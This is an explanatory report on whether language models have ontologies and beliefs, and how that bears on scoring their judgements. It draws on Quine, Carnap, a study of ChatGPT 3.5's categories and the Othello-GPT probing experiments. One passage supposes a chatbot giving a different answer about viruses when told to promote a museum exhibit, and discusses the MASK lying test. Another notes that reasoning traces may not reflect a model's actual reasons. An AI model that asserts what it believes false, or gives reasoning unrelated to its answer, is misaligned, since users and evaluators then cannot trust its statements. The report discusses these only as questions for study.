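# Do language models have ontologies and epistemic states, and does it matter for evaluating their judgements?

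## What is being asked, and when the answer would matter

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what text comes next in a given passage. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays, sort documents, estimate risks and answer factual questions. In this report, "judgement" means any output that classifies, rates, estimates or decides something, whether or not a mental act lies behind it.

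When a person makes a judgement, philosophers can ask what kinds of things she takes to exist (her ontology) and whether she believes or knows what she says (her epistemic states). People disagree about whether either question makes sense for a language model, and about whether the answers matter to the developers and researchers who test models and draw conclusions from the scores.

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A user asks a chatbot whether a virus is a living thing. The chatbot answers "no" and, when asked how sure it is, reports 80% confidence.

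### How a model produces a judgement

Strictly speaking, the model is only a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁): the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. For the virus question the function might return 0.7 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

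At this point there is a list of probabilities but no answer. Another piece of software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get "No" on one run and "Yes" on the next. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan calls this repeated drawing an inner loop, which runs inside an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the system's. People use "language model" for both the bare function and the whole chatbot, and arguments about belief often go wrong because one side means the function and the other means the chatbot.

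The text the function receives at each step is its context window. It holds the user's question, the earlier turns, and usually some instructions from the developer that the user never sees. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of a hidden opening that introduces "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and shows it answering a couple of easy questions correctly. After such an opening, a correct answer becomes a likely continuation. If a character in a horror story asks the virus question instead, the likely continuation may be quite different. An instance is a model together with the particular text in its context window, and two instances of one model can give opposite answers.

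The 80% comes about in the same way as the "no". Once the user asks for a percentage, the function assigns probabilities to "80", "90", "95" and so on, and the software draws one. This procedure doesn't force the number to match the 0.7 probability that "No" had earlier, so researchers have to measure whether the two tend to agree.

Training explains why the reply sounds like a helpful expert. In pretraining, developers adjust the function until it predicts a huge collection of text well, often trillions of words. The result, a base model, continues documents. Given the virus question, it might continue with four more exam questions. Post-training then adjusts the model on examples of good replies, and after that on people's rankings of replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas,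 and that post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". On this account, the "no" is roughly what the model predicts the Assistant would say. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, are unsure how complete the account is.

Many recent models also write out a long piece of working, called a "reasoning trace", before they reply. The trace becomes part of the context and so changes the probabilities for the answer, but it may not be an accurate record of why the model answered as it did. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. For example, a model might mention metabolism in its trace but answer "no" for some other reason.

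This description does not show that language models lack beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. One sentence in Shanahan's 2022 paper looks like a clear example. It says, in effect, that a bare model does not "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Two years later he wrote that he had never meant it as a reductionist claim. His point was about the word "belief", which ordinarily applies to creatures that can go and look whether the pot is full of water, and he thinks the word fits better as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. The mechanism is therefore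 a reason to use such words carefully.

### Three questions about one answer

Viruses are a good example because biologists also disagree about whether they are alive, and often the disagreement is not about how viruses behave. *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* treats the question as being as much philosophy as biology, since no definition of life yet covers every case. NASA defines life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. *Viruses in astrobiology* interprets "self-sustaining" as excluding viruses, because a virus cannot use matter and energy from outside to build internal order as living things do. The same article reports that other scientists include them because they carry a genome, reproduce and evolve. In *What is life?*, the biochemist Gómez-Márquez (2021) defines life as a preprogrammed, interactive, adaptive and evolutionary process in highly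 organised organic structures, and concludes that viruses are alive.

Most definitions of life that exclude viruses also have awkward exceptions. Science News' *Are viruses alive, not alive or something in between?* gives the example of *Rickettsia*, bacteria that biologists class as living even though they, like viruses, can multiply only inside other cells. Opinions on whether viruses are alive also change easily. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) reports that 79% of students in one introductory microbiology course changed their minds during a debate on the question, compared with 56% for genetic engineering and 25% for childhood immunisation.

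Against this background the chatbot's "no, 80%" raises three separate questions:

- What does the model count as living?
- Does it believe, or know, that viruses are not alive?
- What mark should an evaluation give the answer?

A human student can get full marks for an answer she does not believe. She may have read about giant viruses and privately decided that viruses are alive, but written in the exam that they are not, because that is the textbook answer.

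What the model counts as living is a matter of ontology, an account of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. A greengrocer shelves tomatoes with the vegetables, while a botanist classes them as fruit. They may agree on every fact about how a tomato grows and still classify it differently because they have different purposes.

Belief is the state of taking something to be true. A man who packs an umbrella because of the clouds believes that it may rain. Philosophers disagree over whether his belief is a representation inside him or a pattern in what he does, and much of the argument about language models stems from that disagreement. Credence is degree of belief, which philosophers express as a number from 0 to 1. The man's credence in rain might be 0.8. Knowledge requires more than belief. If he reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, his belief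 about the time is true, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time, because he was right by luck.

Reading a probability as a credence, or degree of belief, makes more sense for whether it will rain than for whether viruses are alive. The weather will settle the first question. But someone could know everything about viruses and still answer "80%" to the second, meaning that she is unsure which definition of "alive" the questioner has in mind, or that about four in five biologists would agree with her. The chatbot's number could mean any of these things, and the number alone doesn't show which.

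Having a belief also differs from describing one. Marks and colleagues had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David secretly wants the job himself, and Linda does not know. Writing this requires some understanding of what each character believes, but not a belief that Linda exists. Marks and colleagues therefore think it sensible to speak of the beliefs of characters, including the Assistant, but risky to attribute beliefs to the model that writes them. Shanahan makes a similar point about an encyclopedia, which contains the knowledge that Burundi lies south of Rwanda but believes nothing. If a model writes "Viruses are not alive", the sentence might express a belief of the model, but it might equally be a line that suits the Assistant or a report of what textbooks contain.

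Knowing the word for a category is likewise different from having the category. A child can recite that whales are mammals and still assume that they lay eggs, because she has learned the word but little of the category. A forager who can't name a single family of mushrooms may sort the edible from the poisonous without a mistake. So if a model answers "no" when asked whether viruses are alive, that one answer is weak evidence about what it classifies as living. It would help to see whether the same model leaves viruses out when a user asks it to list the organisms in a drop of seawater.

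Another question is what would hold the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-beliefs", and that each quasi-agent is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware running it. If the same question gets a "no" in one conversation and a "yes" in another, a model that held both beliefs would be contradicting itself, but on Chalmers's view two quasi-agents disagree and neither need be inconsistent.

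### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluator gives a model items, which are questions or tasks, and scores its outputs. Scoring requires an answer key, or a rubric describing what a good reply contains if replies are open-ended, and a scoring rule that turns the comparison with the key or rubric into a number. People then draw conclusions from that number, and this part of the evaluation gets the least scrutiny.

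The review question "Why are viruses not considered living?" in OpenStax's *Biology for AP® Courses*, a textbook for American secondary-school students, takes the classification of viruses for granted. Its four answer options include that viruses are not made of cells and that they are parasites that need a host. The second reason would also exclude *Rickettsia* bacteria, so a careful student has grounds to prefer the first. But no option allows her to reply that some biologists do consider viruses living.

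The chatbot's score depends on which answer key is used. A common scoring rule for stated confidence squares the gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer in the key is "no", the chatbot's 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the key follows Gómez-Márquez, the same output scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is sixteen times as high.

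Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, contains a rule that would catch this problem: two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. "Is a virus alive?" fails this test, and although "Does this textbook class viruses as living?" passes, it is a different question. The guide also recommends running each item several times, because outputs vary. The evaluator must then decide what to measure, since a system that succeeds on 75% of single attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The first figure is more relevant to whether the model can produce the right answer, and the second to whether someone can rely on it every time.

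Code can mark answers when an exact match is enough, and human experts can mark the rest. Increasingly, a second language model does the marking. The model under evaluation produces the answers, and a judge model marks them, usually with a rubric. Disagreement over whether viruses are alive can cause trouble in either role. If a judge model treats "viruses are not alive" as fact, it may mark down a well-argued essay that follows Gómez-Márquez, wrongly lowering the score of the model that wrote it. Anthropic advises developers to check the accuracy of judge models against human experts, but this helps only to the extent that the experts agree.

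### When a philosophical answer would change something

Evaluators can test a model before philosophers agree on what belief is, because a philosophical question is relevant to an evaluation only if a different answer would change which items the evaluator uses, how she scores them, or what she may conclude from the score.

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a chatbot can drill students for an exam based on a particular textbook. The publisher tests it with questions and an answer key taken from the book, and finds that it gives the book's answer on 94 of 100 questions. If a philosopher then proved that language models have beliefs, or that they have none, the publisher would still use the same test and could justifiably draw the same conclusion. The question of belief would become relevant only if the publisher made the stronger claim, in its advertising, that the chatbot *knows*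 biology.

An evaluation of lying, by contrast, depends from the start on whether the chatbot has beliefs, because lying is usually understood as asserting something one believes to be false. Suppose the chatbot answers "no" when asked neutrally whether viruses are alive, but tells a visitor "yes" after the evaluator instructs it to promote a museum exhibition called "The Smallest Living Things". The "yes" is a lie only if the chatbot believes that viruses are not alive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that MASK, an existing evaluation of lying, explicitly assumes that models have beliefs which a tester can elicit. If that assumption holds, the evaluator can score the "yes" as a lie and count it towards a conclusion about honesty. Otherwise, she has learned that the chatbot's answers change with the prompt, which is useful to a museum that plans to use it but is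 a finding about consistency rather than honesty.

Even if we grant the premise, the question about viruses would be a poor one for her test. The word "living" in the exhibition's title could have changed which definition of life the model used. A human guide could also call viruses alive in the gallery and deny it in a seminar without lying. The evaluator would have to put the same definition of life in both prompts or choose a different question.

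## Ontological commitment in what a model writes

A chatbot's replies are texts, whatever goes on inside it, and philosophers have ways of working out what must exist for a text to be true. They call these things the text's ontological commitments. The commitments don't depend on who or what wrote the text. A report that snow fell on Ben Nevis is committed to the existence of snow even if an automatic weather station composed it.

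### What a sentence requires to exist

The standard test for ontological commitment comes from *On What There Is* (1948), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Names are a poor guide to commitments, because someone can use the name "Pegasus" to deny that Pegasus exists. Quine therefore looks at words like "something" and "everything", which logicians express with variables. "Some dogs are white" becomes ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x)), or "there is something, x, that is a dog and is white". A text is committed to whatever its variables must be able to stand for if the text is to be true. For this sentence to be true, x must be able to stand for at least one white dog, but not for whiteness or doghood. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires x to stand for a species, which is an abstract thing and not an animal. Someone who asserts this but denies that species exist has to find a paraphrase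 whose variables don't have to stand for species.

The chatbot's "no" commits it to very little. "Viruses are not living things" becomes ∀x (Virus(x) → ¬Living(x)), meaning that anything that is a virus is not living. This would be true even if there were no viruses or living things, so asserting it doesn't commit the chatbot to the existence of either. Biologists on both sides agree that viruses exist and disagree about how to classify them. Their commitments differ only when we add other sentences. Someone who holds that there are viruses, that they have no cells and that they are alive is committed to living things without cells. Someone who accepts the first two claims but denies that viruses are alive doesn't have that commitment, although both people accept the same objects under the microscope.

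Quine's test also misses some commitments. "Someone is a parent", or ∃x Parent(x), needs only a parent as the value of x, but nobody can be a parent without a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* treats this as a counterexample and describes a rival, the entailment account, on which a text is committed to things of kind K if and only if it entails that Ks exist. On that account, "Someone is a parent" is committed to children as well.

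The drawback of entailment accounts is that people have to agree about what entails what. "There is water in the glass" entails that hydrogen exists if entailment means that the first claim could not be true without the second. It does not entail this under a stricter notion, which counts only what an ideally rational reader could work out from the sentence without doing any chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entailment accounts have a good claim to describe correctly what commitment is, but they do not provide a neutral test for it.

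Both accounts apply to texts first, and to people only through the texts they accept. An actor who says on stage that there are ghosts isn't committed to ghosts, because he isn't putting the line forward as true. This makes the notion convenient for studying language models, since we can work out a reply's commitments before deciding whether anything accepts the reply.

### Is the virus question about viruses or about words?

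Knowing what a reply is committed to doesn't tell us whether the reply is right. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap offers a reason why some disputes about what exists never end. He separates questions asked within a linguistic framework from questions about the framework itself. A framework is a way of talking about some kind of thing, with rules for testing claims about it.

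Carnap calls a question internal when it is asked within a framework, which is a way of talking with its own rules. Everyday talk about physical things is one framework. Observation or historical research can answer its internal questions, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk or whether King Arthur really lived. Whether there is a prime number greater than 100 is internal to the framework of numbers, and a proof answers it. An external question, such as whether numbers exist at all, is asked before anyone has accepted the rules for talking about numbers. Carnap suspects that such questions have no factual content. He thinks the only choice left is the practical one of whether to talk that way, which people can base on how efficient and fruitful it is.

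The question of whether viruses are alive can be either kind. If the user specifies NASA's definition of life, the question is internal, and the answer depends on whether viruses are self-sustaining in the sense the definition requires. If she gives no definition, she is closer to asking how we should use the word "living", and further research on viruses may not settle that.

Carnap's distinction applies only loosely here, because his external questions concern whole systems of entities rather than the boundary of one word. Philosophers also disagree about what he meant by a framework. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's interpretation, on which a framework is a natural language, such as English. On that interpretation, anyone who asks in English whether viruses are alive is asking an internal question, but English usage may not determine an answer.

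Carnap's distinction also affects how we should read replies that seem to conflict. "Viruses are alive" and "viruses are not alive" contradict each other only if the same rules govern "alive" in both. If a chatbot writes the first in a reply about evolution and the second in a reply about metabolism, it may have used "alive" in two senses, as biologists do.

### What ChatGPT 3.5 wrote about monkeys, hammers and shadows

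Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, looked for ontological commitments in the replies of ChatGPT 3.5. A top-level ontology is a scheme of the most general categories, such as "object" and "event", under which more specialised ones can be arranged. Engineers usually build such schemes by hand, but some had begun using language models to help, so Köhler and Neuhaus had a practical reason to find out what categories the models' replies contain. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so their examples are not evidence about current models.

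Köhler and Neuhaus begin by separating several meanings of "ontology". An ontology can be a document, such as a downloadable file of chemical terms. It can be how a person or group conceives of a domain, such as human anatomy as the ancient physician Galen understood it. It can also be the categories that a part of reality actually has. They argue that a language model has no ontology in any of these senses. Its training texts may include ontology files, but the trained model does not contain copies of them. It has no access to reality beyond those texts. Their most contentious claim is that it has no conception of anything.

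They therefore define a fourth sense, which applies to texts. The first half of their Definition 1 is a version of the entailment account: a text is committed to a category exactly when the text logically entails that the category has members. The second half defines an ontology of the text as a set of sentences about how those categories relate to one another. The ontology must be consistent with the text or, if the text contradicts itself, conflict with as few of its sentences as possible.

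This allowance protects only the second half of the definition. In standard logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so by the first half a transcript with one contradiction is committed to everything, including angels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for other accounts of commitment, using the example of naive set theory, which is inconsistent but seems to be committed only to sets. One solution is to use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. For chatbot transcripts, it may be simpler to apply the definition to one consistent reply at a time.

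To find the categories, Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT about ordinary things, with questions such as "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" ChatGPT replied that the main difference is that "one is a living organism and the other is an inanimate object". Köhler and Neuhaus had mentioned neither category. They then used the categories from such replies in further questions, such as how a monkey differs from its behaviour and whether shadows are inanimate objects. They varied the wording, kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently in different contexts, and published the transcripts.

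A strict logician could object that "a monkey is a living organism" does not entail that monkeys exist, just as "a unicorn has one horn" does not entail that unicorns exist. Like the chatbot's "no" about viruses, these replies are better evidence of how ChatGPT classifies things than of what must exist for the replies to be true.

The hierarchy they recovered has "entity" at the top. Below it are:

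- **Concrete entities**, which are either objects or occurrences. Objects are natural or artificial, and natural objects are living (a bird) or non-living (a stone). Occurrences include actions, such as a skateboarder's kickflip, and phenomena, such as birds flying south for the winter.
- **Abstract entities**, which include concepts, values, processes and characteristics.
- **Features**, such as the roundness of one particular apple, which can be concrete or abstract.

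Some of this hierarchy is traditional. Köhler and Neuhaus trace its division between living and non-living things back to Aristotle. It has no category between the two, so a virus would have to go in one or the other. Other parts are odd. Actions are classed as concrete, but processes, such as photosynthesis, are classed as abstract, even though processes are composed of actions. Basic Formal Ontology, a well-known scheme built by hand, has no category for abstract entities, so an engineer who used GPT-3.5 to extend an ontology based on that scheme would get incoherent results unless her prompts corrected for the difference.

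ChatGPT did not always keep to these categories. It defined physical entities as having a tangible, material existence and abstract entities as lacking one, which ought to put everything in exactly one group. But it sometimes replied that shadows lack a tangible, material existence and yet are not abstract. In one session it gave national flags as an example of something with both physical and abstract characteristics, but when the researchers asked which of the two a national flag is, it answered that it is physical and not abstract. In two conversations it gave opposite answers to the same question about whether a shadow is a concrete entity. It also changed what it meant by "exist". It agreed that the late Kirk Douglas is Michael Douglas's father and that this entails that Kirk Douglas exists, then replied that he "no longer exists in the physical sense".

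### Why a direct question gets a textbook answer

Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT directly for the most general categories it uses to organise its knowledge. It answered with categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used when it compared monkeys to hammers. Rewording the question slightly also produced a different answer. They conclude that ChatGPT cannot introspect on its commitments.

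The way a model produces text suggests why. Phrases like "general ontological categories" occur mainly in philosophical writing, so a model is likely to follow them with the kind of list philosophers write. Producing that list doesn't require the model to check how it classified a hammer in another conversation. People have a milder version of the same difficulty. Most English speakers say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", but few can state the rule they are following, and some will offer a half-remembered one from school.

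*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal online comparison, reports what five models from 2024 and early 2025 said when asked directly how they would answer questions from a survey of philosophers "if you had opinions on them". On abstract objects, four of the models chose Platonism, the view that things such as numbers exist independently of our minds. The fifth, Gemini 1.5, leaned towards nominalism, which denies that there are abstract objects. Each answer is a standard label with a sentence or so of explanation.

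By Quine's criterion, such a label settles little about the ontological commitments of what a model writes. A text stating that there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010, namely 1009, is committed to the existence of numbers even if its author professes nominalism. The author can avoid this commitment only by paraphrasing the statement without numbers. So if Gemini 1.5 helped a pupil find that prime, its reply was committed to the existence of numbers, which it had expressed doubt about in the survey.

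Indirect questions can also steer the answer. Asking how a monkey differs from a hammer encourages a contrast between living and inanimate things. Asking how a virus differs from a pebble might lead a model to mention genes and evolution, while asking how it differs from a bacterium might lead the model to mention that viruses lack cells. Finding out how a model classifies viruses would therefore require several comparisons and a check on whether the answers agree.

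### Does the model have an ontology of its own?

Köhler and Neuhaus believe they have described the ontology of some texts, not how ChatGPT itself conceives of the world. Their argument has two parts. The first is that a conception of the world requires an understanding of the concepts involved and an intention to communicate, and that language models have neither. They compare models to a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!", which nobody would credit with a theory of possible worlds.

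Köhler and Neuhaus then consider the reply that a model might absorb the combined views of the millions of people who wrote its training texts, much as the parrot's sentence reflects its trainer's views. They answer with the second part of their argument: minor changes to a prompt can produce contradictory sentences, so a model's texts often fail to express any coherent view. They conclude that the model's parameters contain no implicit conception for the right prompts to reveal.

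The parrot comparison is weaker than it looks, because a parrot can repeat its sentence but can't say whether a possible world is more like a hammer or a number. The study depended on ChatGPT's ability to apply categories from earlier replies to new cases. ChatGPT might do this through shallow associations between words, without understanding the categories, but showing that it doesn't understand them would require evidence about how it sorts the cases. Köhler and Neuhaus take the claim that models lack comprehension from earlier critics. If the only support for that claim is that models generate text token by token, the argument is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

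Having a conception of the world may not require an intention to communicate. A forager who can sort mushrooms but not name them has a conception of which are edible, whether or not she wants to tell anyone. So a model could have categories of some kind without intending to communicate, and researchers can look for those categories in its internal activations.

The argument from inconsistency has better evidence, but being inconsistent is different from being unstable. The logician Gottlob Frege based his definition of numbers on a theory that turned out to be inconsistent. He certainly had a conception of number, and the hidden contradiction did not make him change his answers from one day to the next. ChatGPT's replies about shadows are more troubling because it gave opposite answers to the same question when nothing relevant had changed. Most of the microbiology students mentioned earlier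 also changed their minds about viruses during a single debate, but they had heard arguments in the meantime.

Some of the study's results count against the argument. Köhler and Neuhaus report a "stable core" of commitments that recurred in many conversations, and say that rewording a prompt usually made no significant difference. Part of this stability comes from selection, because they left out categories that ChatGPT used inconsistently. They also do not report how often its answers agreed. The obvious explanation for the rest of the stability is that the people who wrote the training texts mostly agree about birds and stones, and that the model has learned the distinctions they share. This explanation is close to the reply that the argument was meant to rule out.

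The contradictions may not be entirely random either. ChatGPT classed glaciers as objects in one session and as occurrences in another, but did not switch within a session. We'd expect this if it used the words consistently within each conversation but differently between them. Köhler and Neuhaus consider a similar explanation for the shadows, that "entity" might cover everything in one conversation and only objects in the other. They reject it, arguing that readers can't help seeing intentions in generated text and that the difference is purely a matter of chance. But both explanations could be true. A random draw early in a reply may favour one use of "entity", and the rest of the reply then follows it, because each new token depends on the text so far. The flags are harder to explain this way, since ChatGPT gave both answers in the same session.

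Before we attribute a category to a model itself, we have to decide how stable its answers must be. Some disagreement is inevitable when software draws the answers at random. If a model classifies shadows as "concrete" with probability p each time, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 this is 18%, so a model with a strong tendency to classify shadows as concrete can still produce two contradictory transcripts. The probability rises to 50% for p = 0.5, where the model has no tendency either way.

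Developers can remove the randomness so that identical prompts always get identical replies, but Köhler and Neuhaus point out that a trivial rewording may still change the answer. An evaluator should therefore measure separately how much the answers vary when she repeats a question and when she rephrases it. She should also treat a change of purpose as a separate case, because a model that calls viruses living in a discussion of evolution but not in one of metabolism may be using two definitions. If the answer depends on whether she writes "alive" or "living", there is little reason to attribute either classification to the model.

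How stable a model's answers need to be depends on what the user wants to claim. One reply is enough to show what that reply is committed to. An engineer who wants a model to place 20 terms in a hierarchy needs much more stability. If the model places each term correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. She has to check its work carefully, but she doesn't need to know whether the model has a conception of anything, because the answer would change neither her checks nor what she can conclude from them.

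The claim that the model itself counts viruses as non-living is stronger. There is no agreed threshold for this, but a reasonable standard is the one we would apply to a person. The model should give the same answer to rephrased questions about as consistently as a biologist would, and that answer should fit the way it classifies similar cases. Judging by the stable core, ChatGPT 3.5 may have met this standard for birds and stones. It did not meet it for shadows, though many people would hesitate over those too. If a newer model did classify shadows consistently, the argument from inconsistency would be much weaker against that model, and the case against its having an ontology of its own would rest mainly on the comparison with a parrot.

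## Categories inside the model

Köhler and Neuhaus studied only the text that ChatGPT produced. But a model's answers could vary from prompt to prompt even if its internal states sorted things consistently. A model that had states that sort things into kinds, and used them to produce its answers, would have an ontology in a stronger sense than its texts do. Researchers can test whether a model has such states and whether it uses them, because they can record and change any number in its calculation.

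### How a probe works

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of steps, called layers. Activations last only as long as the calculation, unlike the weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produces.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. To look for the category "living thing", a researcher could run a model on sentences about dogs, ferns, pebbles and teaspoons, record the activations at one layer and label each example as living or non-living. She would train the probe on most of the examples and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test examples, the activations contain information about which things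 are alive. She could then see how it classifies borderline cases such as viruses.

A probe can find only the categories a researcher has trained it to find, and the model may not use the information the probe detects. Millière and Buckner therefore call an internal state a representation of something only if it carries information about that thing and the information guides what the model does. For example, a probe might detect from a model's activations that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to interfere with it. When they erased it in one experiment, the model became worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

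The researcher could do something similar with viruses by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with living things. She could then check whether the chatbot's "no" becomes "yes" and whether viruses now appear in its list of seawater organisms. If the "no" changed but the list did not, she would have found something closer to a stock answer than to a category.

### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

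The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the training data included neither the rules nor any mention of a board.

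After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so even that network contains enough information about the moves for a probe to do better than always guessing "empty". The drop from 26% to 1.7% is the evidence that training produced a representation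 of the board.

To find out whether the model used this representation, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the alteration to 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

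### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done so badly because they were trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with only 75% for a linear probe for black, white and empty.

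A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is black. A weighted sum cannot express this either-or condition, so the linear probes failed. Nonlinear probes could work out the colour by combining whose disc it is with which colour the current player has. The model's own categories also suit its task. The rule about trapping discs is the same for both players, so a model that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once.

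Because these categories correspond to simple directions in the activations, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer. They also found a "flipped" category, which marks discs that have just changed colour and which nobody had looked for in the earlier study.

| Change to the activations | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
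|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Remove the "flipped" mark from a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These categories differ from the ones the researchers started with, but they describe the same objects. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white". A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks categories in some area. If a probe for "living" gave erratic results on viruses, the model might have no settled way of classifying them, or it might classify them by whether they have cells and whether they evolve.

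Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be enough by then, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves in these late positions, so the model seems to use both methods. Later studies that Millière and Buckner review describe Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions.

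The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

### Accurate predictions without the expected categories

If a model sorts Othello games by the position on the board, we might expect it to do so when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training models further on a small sample of labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that generalises by position should give those sequences the same label. It should not consistently give matching labels to sequences that lead to different positions.

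Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer more likely to generalise by position. Training improved four other types of network on the first measure but made all of them worse on the second.

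The models tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This grouping is enough for predicting the next legal move, which is all that the original training rewarded, though a human player would have little use for it.

This is compatible with Nanda's results, because a model can use a representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns a new task. Also, editing activations tests the model as it is, while Vafa's method tests it after more training.

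In their other main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

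Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned a patchwork of rules for particular tasks. But a model can fail to find Newton's categories and still have others. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted their positions very accurately before anyone had formulated a law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws the same contrast between geometric patterns and the forces that explain them, and says the reason for the transformer's failure is still unclear. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravity after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

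Here the model's categories clearly matter for evaluating it. The transformer would score almost perfectly on a test of predicted positions, which would justify using it to predict positions. The same score would justify using it to calculate forces only if it predicted positions using something like Newton's law.

### Do language models sort things as people do?

Othello and planetary motion are convenient test cases because researchers know the exact state of the board or the solar system. Ordinary language has no such known state to check against, so researchers usually compare a model's categories with human ones.

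Li and colleagues mention a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the geometry of the model's activations for colours was related to a standard three-dimensional map of colour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat results like this as evidence that a model's representations share the structure of what they represent.

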